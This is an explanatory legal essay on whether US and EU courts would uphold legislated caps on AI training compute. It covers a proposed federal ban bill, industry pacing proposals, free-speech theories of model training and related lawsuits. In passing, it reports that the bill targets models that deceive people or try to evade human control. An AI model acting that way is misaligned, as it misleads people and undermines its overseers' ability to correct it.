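# Constitutional obstacles to legislated caps on AI training

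## What a training cap would do and how courts would review it

A training cap is a law that forbids training an artificial intelligence model above a stated level of computation or capability, permanently or for a time. Neither the United States nor the European Union has one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one to the US Congress in September 2026. Their bill raises the question of whether a legislature may stop a company from building a model before anyone has used it, which no court has yet had to answer.

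A developer in the United States could argue that a training cap abridges speech protected by the First Amendment, or that Congress or a state had no power to pass it. It could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment for property that the law had made useless. In the EU, a developer would rely mostly on Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. All of these arguments depend on what exactly the cap forbids.

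### Training and how to measure it

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights are set by a training run, and nobody writes them by hand. The run starts with random values, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run handles millions of these predictions at a time and shifts the weights hundreds of thousands of times or more. The developer ends up with a file of weights that it can copy, run, sell access to, or fine-tune, which means training the model a little further on narrower data.

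Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, often counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models engineers use a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments that a program cuts the text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the run works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on about 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁵.

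The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at that number, 10²⁵ operations, which is large but no longer unusual. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about a month and 100,000 in about three days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI training, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It puts xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, fifty times the threshold. These are estimates because most leading developers have stopped publishing the inputs. On these figures, a cap at 10²⁵ would forbid training another model with as much computation as GPT-4, as well as models larger than any yet built.

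The approximation also hides some choices that a statute's drafters have to make. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for those models the formula has to count only that fraction. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so much of the compute goes into generating text rather than changing weights. Whether the compute spent generating text counts toward the limit depends on how the statute is written, and this would matter to a developer near the limit.

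### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House text generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training used at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Counting only floating-point operations would leave a gap, since some chips can do much of the work in whole-number arithmetic. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

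Two prohibitions follow, and they would fare differently in court. The first is a pause with no fixed end date. Until the department has its full staff and has issued the required safety rules, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that is not already public. Because the executive branch controls when those conditions are met, a president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by not staffing it.

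The ban on modification covers more than the phrase "training cap" suggests. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also made the weights available for anyone to download. A university group that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one four-thousandth of the threshold. On The Standard's account of the bill, the group would still violate the pause, because the restriction depends on the system being modified, not the size of the new run.

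The other prohibition is permanent and concerns what a system can do. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, uses a broader definition that includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to that level. A prosecutor could try to apply that language to some existing models. The press release's definition is narrower and closer to The Standard's account of the House bill, but a jury would still have to decide what "most domains" means. The bill also bans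 what Casar calls AI that builds AI, and it would reach any model that could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, deceives people, or tries to evade their control, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

When the pause ended, a permission system would replace it. Scripps News reports that a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter, would have to give regulators access to its systems, staff and facilities, and could not release an advanced model without federal approval.

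A person who recklessly breaches some of the bill's provisions risks a fine and up to 20 years in prison, while others risk a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business. Sanders has compared the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

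Vague wording is a greater legal risk when a law carries prison terms. The due process clause of the Fifth Amendment requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because it was too unclear which crimes it covered. The compute threshold is unlikely to be struck down on those grounds, because a developer can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts. The ban on superintelligence is more vulnerable, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it.

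The bill is a long way from enactment. It went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The midterm elections of 3 November may have changed its chances; the progressive site Common Dreams, in a donor appeal, called the result a Democratic landslide. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the Act under new bill numbers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, has asked Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports. President Trump can still veto the bill, and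 his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

### Milder designs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a competing outline on 30 November 2026 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). But he does want legislation that would affect training at several points.

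Under the proposal described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, developers would have to assess the safety, alignment and security risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or approved third parties would test models and could block unsafe ones, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing this wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has started a voluntary 14-day wait and moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January.

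The fifth element of Amodei's outline comes closest to a cap. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would make it possible to block training, as well as deployment, when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and the safeguards have not kept up. The outline and the Sanders–Casar bill are therefore closer on this point than the rhetoric on either side suggests, since both would let the law stop a training run. The bill would stop every run above a numerical threshold until there are rules, whereas the outline would let runs go ahead unless somebody finds a specific gap between capability and protection.

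Which policy is better depends a good deal on whether anybody can find such gaps in time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can. Common Dreams reports their view that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case review would officially approve development that was still dangerous. If they are right, a crude compute limit has an advantage because it doesn't require that judgement, though it also stops harmless runs. In court, this disagreement would become a dispute about how closely a law must fit its purpose.

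Two other kinds of AI law resemble caps but raise different constitutional problems. One is a disclosure duty, which lets a company train whatever it likes but requires it to tell the public or the government something about it. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company that objected would argue that the state was compelling it to speak. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* outlines a June 2026 draft in Congress that similarly relies on developers' own safety frameworks, together with independent verification organisations.

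A limit on release lets a company train a model but restricts what it may do with the result. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text congress.wiki reproduces, would tie deployment to a federal testing programme. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous deployments of the most powerful models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The executive branch has already tried a similar limit without a new statute, when an export-control directive in June 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

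A training cap applies before there is a model, any output or anything to publish. The government can therefore argue that it is regulating an industrial process, while a challenger can argue that a law that prevents expression from coming into existence is worse than one that punishes it afterwards. The Sanders–Casar bill pauses both the training and the deployment of unreleased systems, and a court might uphold one restriction and reject the other.

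### Bringing a challenge

American courts review a law only when someone with standing sues. Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that the law causes and that a judgment could cure. A developer with a scheduled training run, such as the one Anthropic has planned for January, would have little trouble showing this. The university group with its copy of Llama 3.1 could probably sue as well, and so could a cloud company that had lost a contract to rent out chips. Ordinary users who wanted better chatbots would have a harder time. The Supreme Court recognises a right to receive speech, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) it held that people cannot sue over the suppression of someone else's speech unless they have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker.

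A plaintiff could get a ruling on the cap without risking 20 years in prison. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a plaintiff may sue before any prosecution if it intends to do something the law forbids, the Constitution arguably protects that conduct, and the threat of prosecution is credible. The suit would name the officials who enforce the cap, meaning the secretary and the attorney general for a federal law or the state's attorney general for a state law.

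The plaintiff then chooses between an as-applied and a facial challenge. An as-applied challenge attacks the law only as it bears on the plaintiff's own conduct, such as one company's training run on one body of text. A facial challenge attacks the law as a whole, and the Supreme Court has made these hard to win. Under the usual rule, from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger must show that there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid. First Amendment cases follow a rule that is easier for challengers, under which a court strikes down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones. Even so, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent two challenges to state social-media laws back to the lower courts because nobody had worked through the full range of what the laws covered.

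That precedent would make it harder to challenge a compute cap on its face. The threshold applies to any large enough training run, whatever the model is for, so in principle it covers models that forecast weather or steer drones as well as chatbots. Even if training a chatbot counts as speech, a challenger would have to show how the cap's unconstitutional applications compare with all the others. An as-applied suit by a single developer avoids this problem, but a victory would be narrower.

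A lawsuit can take years, while a training run takes weeks or months and the resulting model is soon out of date. A challenger would therefore ask at once for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, showing a likely win usually establishes irreparable harm too, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable.

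The balance of hardships seems likely to favor the government. A developer wrongly denied an injunction loses months and perhaps a great deal of money, but a developer wrongly granted one can train the model, whose weights can then be copied or stolen. A judge who took the danger at all seriously might hesitate to allow training that a final judgment could not undo. Under *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction against a federal policy can also generally protect only the parties to the suit, so a developer that had not joined, either directly or through a trade association or class action, would remain under the pause.

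A successful challenge to one provision does not necessarily invalidate the rest of the law. Courts ask whether the remainder can function alone and whether the legislature would have wanted it without the invalid part, and they presume that the legislature would have. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found an exception to the federal ban on robocalls unconstitutional, removed the exception and kept the ban. A court might likewise find the Sanders–Casar bill's prohibition on models that deceive people too vague and strike it out but leave the compute pause in force, which is a reason to examine each provision separately.

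### The levels of scrutiny

A court first asks whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all, and only then how strong a reason the government needs to restrict it. Lawyers call the first question coverage and distinguish it from protection, which is whether the restriction must be struck down. A robber who uses a written note is using words, but the First Amendment does not cover the robbery. If it does not cover training a model either, a free-speech challenge fails and the cap faces only rational-basis review.

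Courts review ordinary economic regulation under the rational-basis test, and laws nearly always pass it. A law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The government does not have to produce evidence, and the challenger has to rule out every reason the legislature might have had. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, even though it conceded that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases. Under this test, the government would not have to justify setting a cap at 10²⁵ rather than 2 × 10²⁵, because legislatures may draw lines and any cap needs a specific number.

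If the First Amendment does cover training, courts would next ask whether the cap targets what models express. A restriction that burdens speech without regard to its content usually gets intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), when it upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under this test, the government bears the burden of proof and needs evidence that the danger is real, but it does not have to choose the least restrictive law possible.

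Strict scrutiny applies when a law singles out speech for its content, as *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) confirmed in a case about a town's rules for signs. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, a test few laws survive. Preventing the destruction of humanity is presumably as compelling as an interest can be, provided the government can prove the risk, so the argument would centre on means. A challenger could use Amodei's outline in a way he may not have intended, by presenting its risk assessments, embedded evaluators and 60-to-90-day wait as less restrictive alternatives that the head of a leading developer supports. The government would cite Westover and Sheffield to answer that a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works, and that nobody can yet tell which models are safe to build.

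Courts apply these three levels to speech claims and to some claims about equal treatment and due process. The arguments about federal power, interstate commerce and property each have their own tests.

### Three versions of the law

The same cap would face different obstacles depending on who enacted it. The federal version is the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a threshold of 10²⁵, an open-ended pause, a permanent ban and penalties. It faces the speech and property claims, as well as the questions of whether Congress may regulate training and whether it may leave so many decisions, including the yearly threshold, to a secretary.

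Suppose next that a state copies the bill, with the same threshold and pause, and its attorney general enforces it. The state law might cover only training runs inside the state. It might also cover developers that train elsewhere and sell to the state's residents, because otherwise they could move their runs across the border. Unlike Congress, the state does not need to point to a power that the Constitution grants. But its law could be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, or under preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Preemption is already under discussion. Anthropic's October draft would preempt certain state laws, Yeni Şafak reports. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei's essay from the following month, which called for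 a federal law that is mainly a floor and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

The European Parliament and the Council would adopt the EU version as a regulation, with the same threshold and pause for anyone who trains a model in the Union. (The EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold, but for extra duties rather than a prohibition.) A member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul the regulation within two months of its publication. A company could do so only if the regulation concerned it directly and individually, and the Court has read "individually" so strictly since *Plaumann* (1963) that even a developer with a run under way would probably fail. Its realistic route is to contest enforcement of the cap before a national court and have that court refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice. The Court would apply a proportionality test rather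 than choose among three levels of scrutiny, asking whether the cap is suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessive in the burden it places on those it binds.

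## The argument that a cap restricts speech

A developer challenging the Sanders–Casar bill on free-speech grounds would first have to persuade a court that training a model is a form of expression. Lawyers who believe it is have mostly challenged other laws, such as bans on chatbots that give expert advice or act as companions to children. Their arguments concern models' output, and the developer would have to extend them to the amount of computation used in training.

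### Developers as editors

Those who make this argument rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social-media companies could remove, rank or label their users' posts. A majority of the Supreme Court explained that a company that compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. The government may not override those choices because it wants a different balance of views.

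Corbin Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, extends this reasoning to AI in *AI + 1A*. In his view, a developer makes editorial choices when it decides which texts a model learns from, what its training rewards and what it should refuse to do. One of his examples is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People were angry with Google because they understood that Google controlled the result, and the company soon changed it. He argues that nobody would have had a reason to care if the pictures had expressed nothing.

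In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Michel Paradis (2024) goes further and claims protection for the model weights themselves. He reasons that every text in the training data is speech and that choosing among the texts is editorial judgement, so encoding the result as numbers shouldn't remove the protection. Copyright law already treats a person who selects and arranges other people's material as having made something new. Paradis imagines training one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC transcripts. They would give very different answers because somebody chose different texts for each.

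*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, gives the most concrete account of how an opinion gets into a model's weights. In its example, a model links the basketball player Nikola Jokić to the word "basketball" with a strength of 0.6, and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with a strength of 0.3. Asked for the best player, the model names Jokić. A developer from Oklahoma City, where Gilgeous-Alexander plays, could fine-tune the model on data that raise his number to 0.9, and the model would then name him instead. xAI calls the example simplified, and real models don't store an opinion in a single number, but developers can train a preference into a model.

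Doğa Özden makes a related argument from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own speech. Özden argues that training a model on stated values is also expression. Some developers do publish their values, as Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. But Colorado had agreed before the ruling that the designer's websites were expressive, and a government defending a training cap would not agree that training is. The designer was also resisting an order to create a message, whereas a cap doesn't require anyone to create anything.

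*Moody* also gives the challengers weaker support than they would like. The Court sent both cases back over the facial challenges, so it did not need the passage about editing to reach its result. Barthold admits this but notes that the majority wrote the passage to guide the lower courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately to ask whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida relied on her question in refusing to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on First Amendment grounds. The suit, brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, later settled.

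Barthold thinks the judge applied the wrong test. In his view, it is enough for First Amendment protection that a person made some choice along the way and that the finished product is expressive. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and the organisers of a Boston parade kept their protection in *Hurley* (1995) although they let almost anybody march. This is a good answer to the claim that chatbots' words belong to nobody, but it applies less directly to a law that leaves those choices alone and limits the computation that follows them.

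### Users as readers

A court that doubts AI companies are speakers might still protect the people who use their products. Barthold considers this the stronger argument because it doesn't require sympathy for a large company. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information in many settings. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court was protecting the American who wanted to read the material, whatever rights its foreign publisher had.

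Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that users are entitled only to the information left after the government has regulated the supplier. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller of stocking an obscene book without having to show that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that a bookseller under such a rule would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. Barthold argues that pressure on an AI company harms its users in the same way. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that xAI made a version of this claim against Colorado.

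In both of these cases, though, the reading matter already existed. Corliss Lamont's magazine had crossed the Pacific, and the books were on the shelf. A user who objects to a training cap wants answers from a model that nobody has built, and can't tell the court what those answers would be. *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) is more useful to the challengers, because the Court did not ask what particular information anyone had missed. It struck down a ban on registered sex offenders using social networks because the ban shut them out of some of the most important places where people exchange views. A cap that left today's chatbots online, though, would not exclude people altogether, as that law did.

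### Creating information

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) seems at first to solve this problem, because the Supreme Court wrote that creating information is speech, as is disseminating it. The Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use, for marketing, of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Barthold cites the opinion for the value of plain facts, which people need before they can argue about anything. A challenger could argue, without having to show that a model's weights communicate an idea, that training creates information because it starts with a collection of text and produces weights containing new information about how the words relate to one another.

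That sentence did not decide the case, however. The Court struck down the law because its restrictions depended on who was speaking and about what. The law let researchers get the same records that it kept from drug companies' sales staff. Vermont had asked the Court to treat the records as a commodity rather than as speech, but the Court said it did not need to consider that request.

A literal reading of the sentence would also cover far more than anyone intends. A clinical trial creates information, yet federal law forbids a company to test a new drug on people without first submitting its plans to the Food and Drug Administration. Courts do not treat that requirement as censorship of the results. If all creation of information were speech, much scientific and industrial regulation would need a First Amendment defence. A judge would probably look for a narrower reading before accepting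 that consequence.

### Singling out a medium

Paradis avoids some of this difficulty by limiting his claim to language models. A model of protein folding or of the game of Go would have only the protection given to scientific data, whereas a language model is made out of speech. He argues that a law that singles out language models by their size or design therefore burdens a medium of expression and should face strict scrutiny. He compares such a law to one about the resolution of images or the tone of music. The Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that single out a medium, as when it struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in *Minneapolis Star* (1983).

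He wrote in July 2024, when the main American examples were reporting duties under President Biden's executive order on AI and California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed. Both used the amount of computation to decide which models to cover. The Sanders–Casar bill does too, and its threshold doesn't mention language. But most models known to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations work with language, and a challenger would say that the sponsors knew this. The government would answer that it chose the threshold because very capable models are dangerous, and that training a weather model of the same size would also have to stop.

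Even if Paradis is right that language models are a medium of expression, his comparisons do not clearly lead to strict scrutiny. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use its sound equipment and technician so it could control the volume. The Supreme Court accepted that music is protected speech, but it applied a milder test and upheld the rule because the rule did not depend on what the bands played. A limit on model size looks more like a limit on volume than like a preference for one kind of music.

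### xAI's lawsuits

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called in June 2026 for test cases. xAI had already brought one on 9 April, when it sued Colorado's attorney general over SB24-205, a 2024 law that would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The law exempted differential treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI objected that to comply it would have to alter its model Grok to reflect the state's views on race.

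xAI's broader claim was that developing an AI model is itself an "expressive act", in the words of JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). To support it, the company described the judgements that go into training, such as whether the ideal answer to a question about climate change and wildfires should stick to the evidence or follow what xAI called a politically correct narrative. People also have to write the rules that human raters use to rank a model's answers, and those rankings shape its weights. The suit relied on *Moody* and *303 Creative*, and also made claims about vagueness, equal protection and interstate commerce.

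The court has not ruled on any of this. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in late April and, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, attacked the law's disclosure requirements as compelled speech and its discrimination rules as race- and sex-conscious. A court could accept either argument without deciding that building a model is expression. A few days later, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company had not yet filed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly asked for the deadlines to be suspended, so the judge did not have to consider who was right.

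In May, Colorado replaced the law before it had taken effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. Developers must instead tell their business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limitations are. EPIC, a privacy organisation that supports state regulation, suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

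The suit was still pending in late November, when Colorado adopted its final rules. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI then had 28 days to seek an injunction and amend its complaint, and that it might not do so. If xAI continues the suit, the duty to disclose is the obvious target. The claim that would matter most to a training cap is that a state may not interfere with how a developer builds its model, but most of the provisions that claim was written to challenge are no longer in the law.

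xAI has also sued Minnesota, over a law about outputs. That law, in force since 1 August 2026, forbids software developers and others to let users create realistic images that add intimate body parts to a photograph of an identifiable person. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* describes it as the first of its kind in the country. xAI sued a few days before the law took effect, calling it a content-based restriction on speech that sweeps too broadly. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, records that a district judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September. He faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months after the law was signed and found no irreparable harm, but didn't discuss whether the company was likely to win.

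On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, suspended the law during xAI's appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Courts usually consider the chance of success before they grant such an injunction, so the judges may well have thought the speech claim had some merit. But the order is no authority for the claim that training is speech. If xAI wins, the ruling will probably concern a ban on a tool because of the pictures people make with it, whereas a compute threshold has nothing to do with the content of pictures.

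### From protected outputs to protected training

A court that accepts that a chatbot's answers are protected speech would still have to explain why a legislature may not limit the computation used to build the chatbot. Barthold objects to governments deciding what a model may say, but he concedes that a state can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and energy use. That concession is awkward for an opponent of caps, because a limit on energy use could have much the same effect as a cap. Reaching the bill's threshold on H100 chips would take between 5 and 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and a law against using more than that for any single computation would stop many of the same training runs. Barthold could reply that a limit designed to prevent better models isn't really an energy rule, since he warns elsewhere against relabelling speech as conduct. He would then need to show that preventing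 better models restricts speech, which is the point in dispute.

A cap also leaves most editorial choices to developers. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* took particular decisions away from the platforms, but a compute limit would allow both Paradis's Fox News model and his MSNBC model if each stayed below the same threshold.

xAI's own description of training adds to the problem. The company lists the points at which a developer makes value judgements: selecting data, fine-tuning, writing the instructions that accompany every query, installing guardrails, and refining the result. It describes the heaviest computation, the cycle of prediction and correction, as a process that runs by itself once the data are in place. A limit on the number of operations falls mainly on that process, while the accompanying instructions use no training compute at all. Reinforcement learning is a partial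 exception, because it can use a lot of compute and the developer decides what earns a reward.

I expect the challengers' best reply in court to be that a limit on quantity can restrict speech even if the government has no interest in the content.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending because a candidate with less money can discuss fewer issues, in less depth, before a smaller audience. A developer could argue that a cap on training compute similarly limits what a model can express. Like a compute cap, a ban on books longer than 100 pages would apply regardless of the opinions expressed, but no court would uphold it.

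The comparison is weak because the spending limits applied to money spent on political speech, and the page limit would apply only to books. Extra compute improves a model's conversation, but also its ability to write software, run laboratory equipment or break into a computer network. The bill's sponsors are worried about what such a system might do. Barthold answers in a footnote that a superhuman AI that wants to harm people is too speculative a danger to guide the law, and that giving the government more power would only make matters worse. He may be right about the policy, but a legislature that limits compute because it takes the danger seriously is not trying to control what people read.

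Paradis's theory has a similar gap. He calls a model's weights pure speech, but he thinks the government may more freely regulate the algorithms that process them when those algorithms express only how to do something. A training run applies an algorithm to data. Paradis would say that limiting the run limits the speech it produces, but a court that adopted his distinction could just as easily treat a cap on the number of operations as a regulation of the algorithm.

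The argument from users' rights is also weaker if existing models stay available. People could still ask today's chatbots whatever they liked, and the government would not be choosing the answers. They would lose the chance of a better model, but none of the cases on the right to receive information recognises a right to have someone build a new source of it.

Other parts of the Sanders–Casar bill are easier to attack. Its prohibitions on models that deceive people, or that could help design a biological weapon, depend partly on what a model might output, so the government could hardly claim they are content-neutral. The pause on modification goes further. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is far above the threshold, so under the pause xAI could keep offering it but could not fine-tune it to answer a political question differently, however little compute that took. This is much closer to *Moody*,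 because the law would stop a company from changing the output of a product the public already uses. A court could uphold the limit on new training runs and still exempt fine-tuning of that kind.

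## The argument that training runs and model weights are not speech

A government defending a cap would say that training is a machine doing arithmetic and that the result is a file of numbers for other machines to use. If a court agreed, the free-speech challenge would fail. No court has decided whether a training run or a set of model weights is speech. The closest rulings concern computer code. In the most recent, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

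### Encryption programs and DVDs

The code cases depend on a distinction between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in languages such as Python or C, which other programmers can read. Before a processor can run a program, other software translates it into object code, a long string of ones and zeros that hardly anybody reads.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it, but the US government then controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a page by EFF, the digital-rights group that represented him, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. The State Department refused permission for both the code and the paper.

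Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him 2-1. The majority held that encryption source code was expression when cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It took no position on object code because it had no evidence that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge saw the source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes share it to show what they have built.

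That ruling has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his code. A judge in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could still find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

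Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. Officials told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it included the restricted software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. It reasoned that what a program does matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government had since amended its rules, and the Sixth Circuit returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

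*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government defending a cap. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that decrypted DVDs, in both source and object code. Film studios sued him under a federal copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate when they share code with one another, including object code, but it upheld the ban because the law targeted what the program made a computer do.

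The Third Circuit recounts that the judges in *Corley* also said a programmer who communicates only with a computer is not speaking in the First Amendment sense. They took the point from *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures. Its sellers expected customers to follow the signals mechanically.

Training a model looks like a clear example of a programmer instructing a computer. But printing a leaflet from a word processor also involves instructing a computer, and banning that would plainly restrict speech. The remark in *Corley* therefore can't mean that the First Amendment never applies to what happens inside a machine, and a court would still have to consider what the instructions are for.

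### The Third Circuit's five factors

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts, including an untraceable plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who lacks a firearms manufacturer's licence. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

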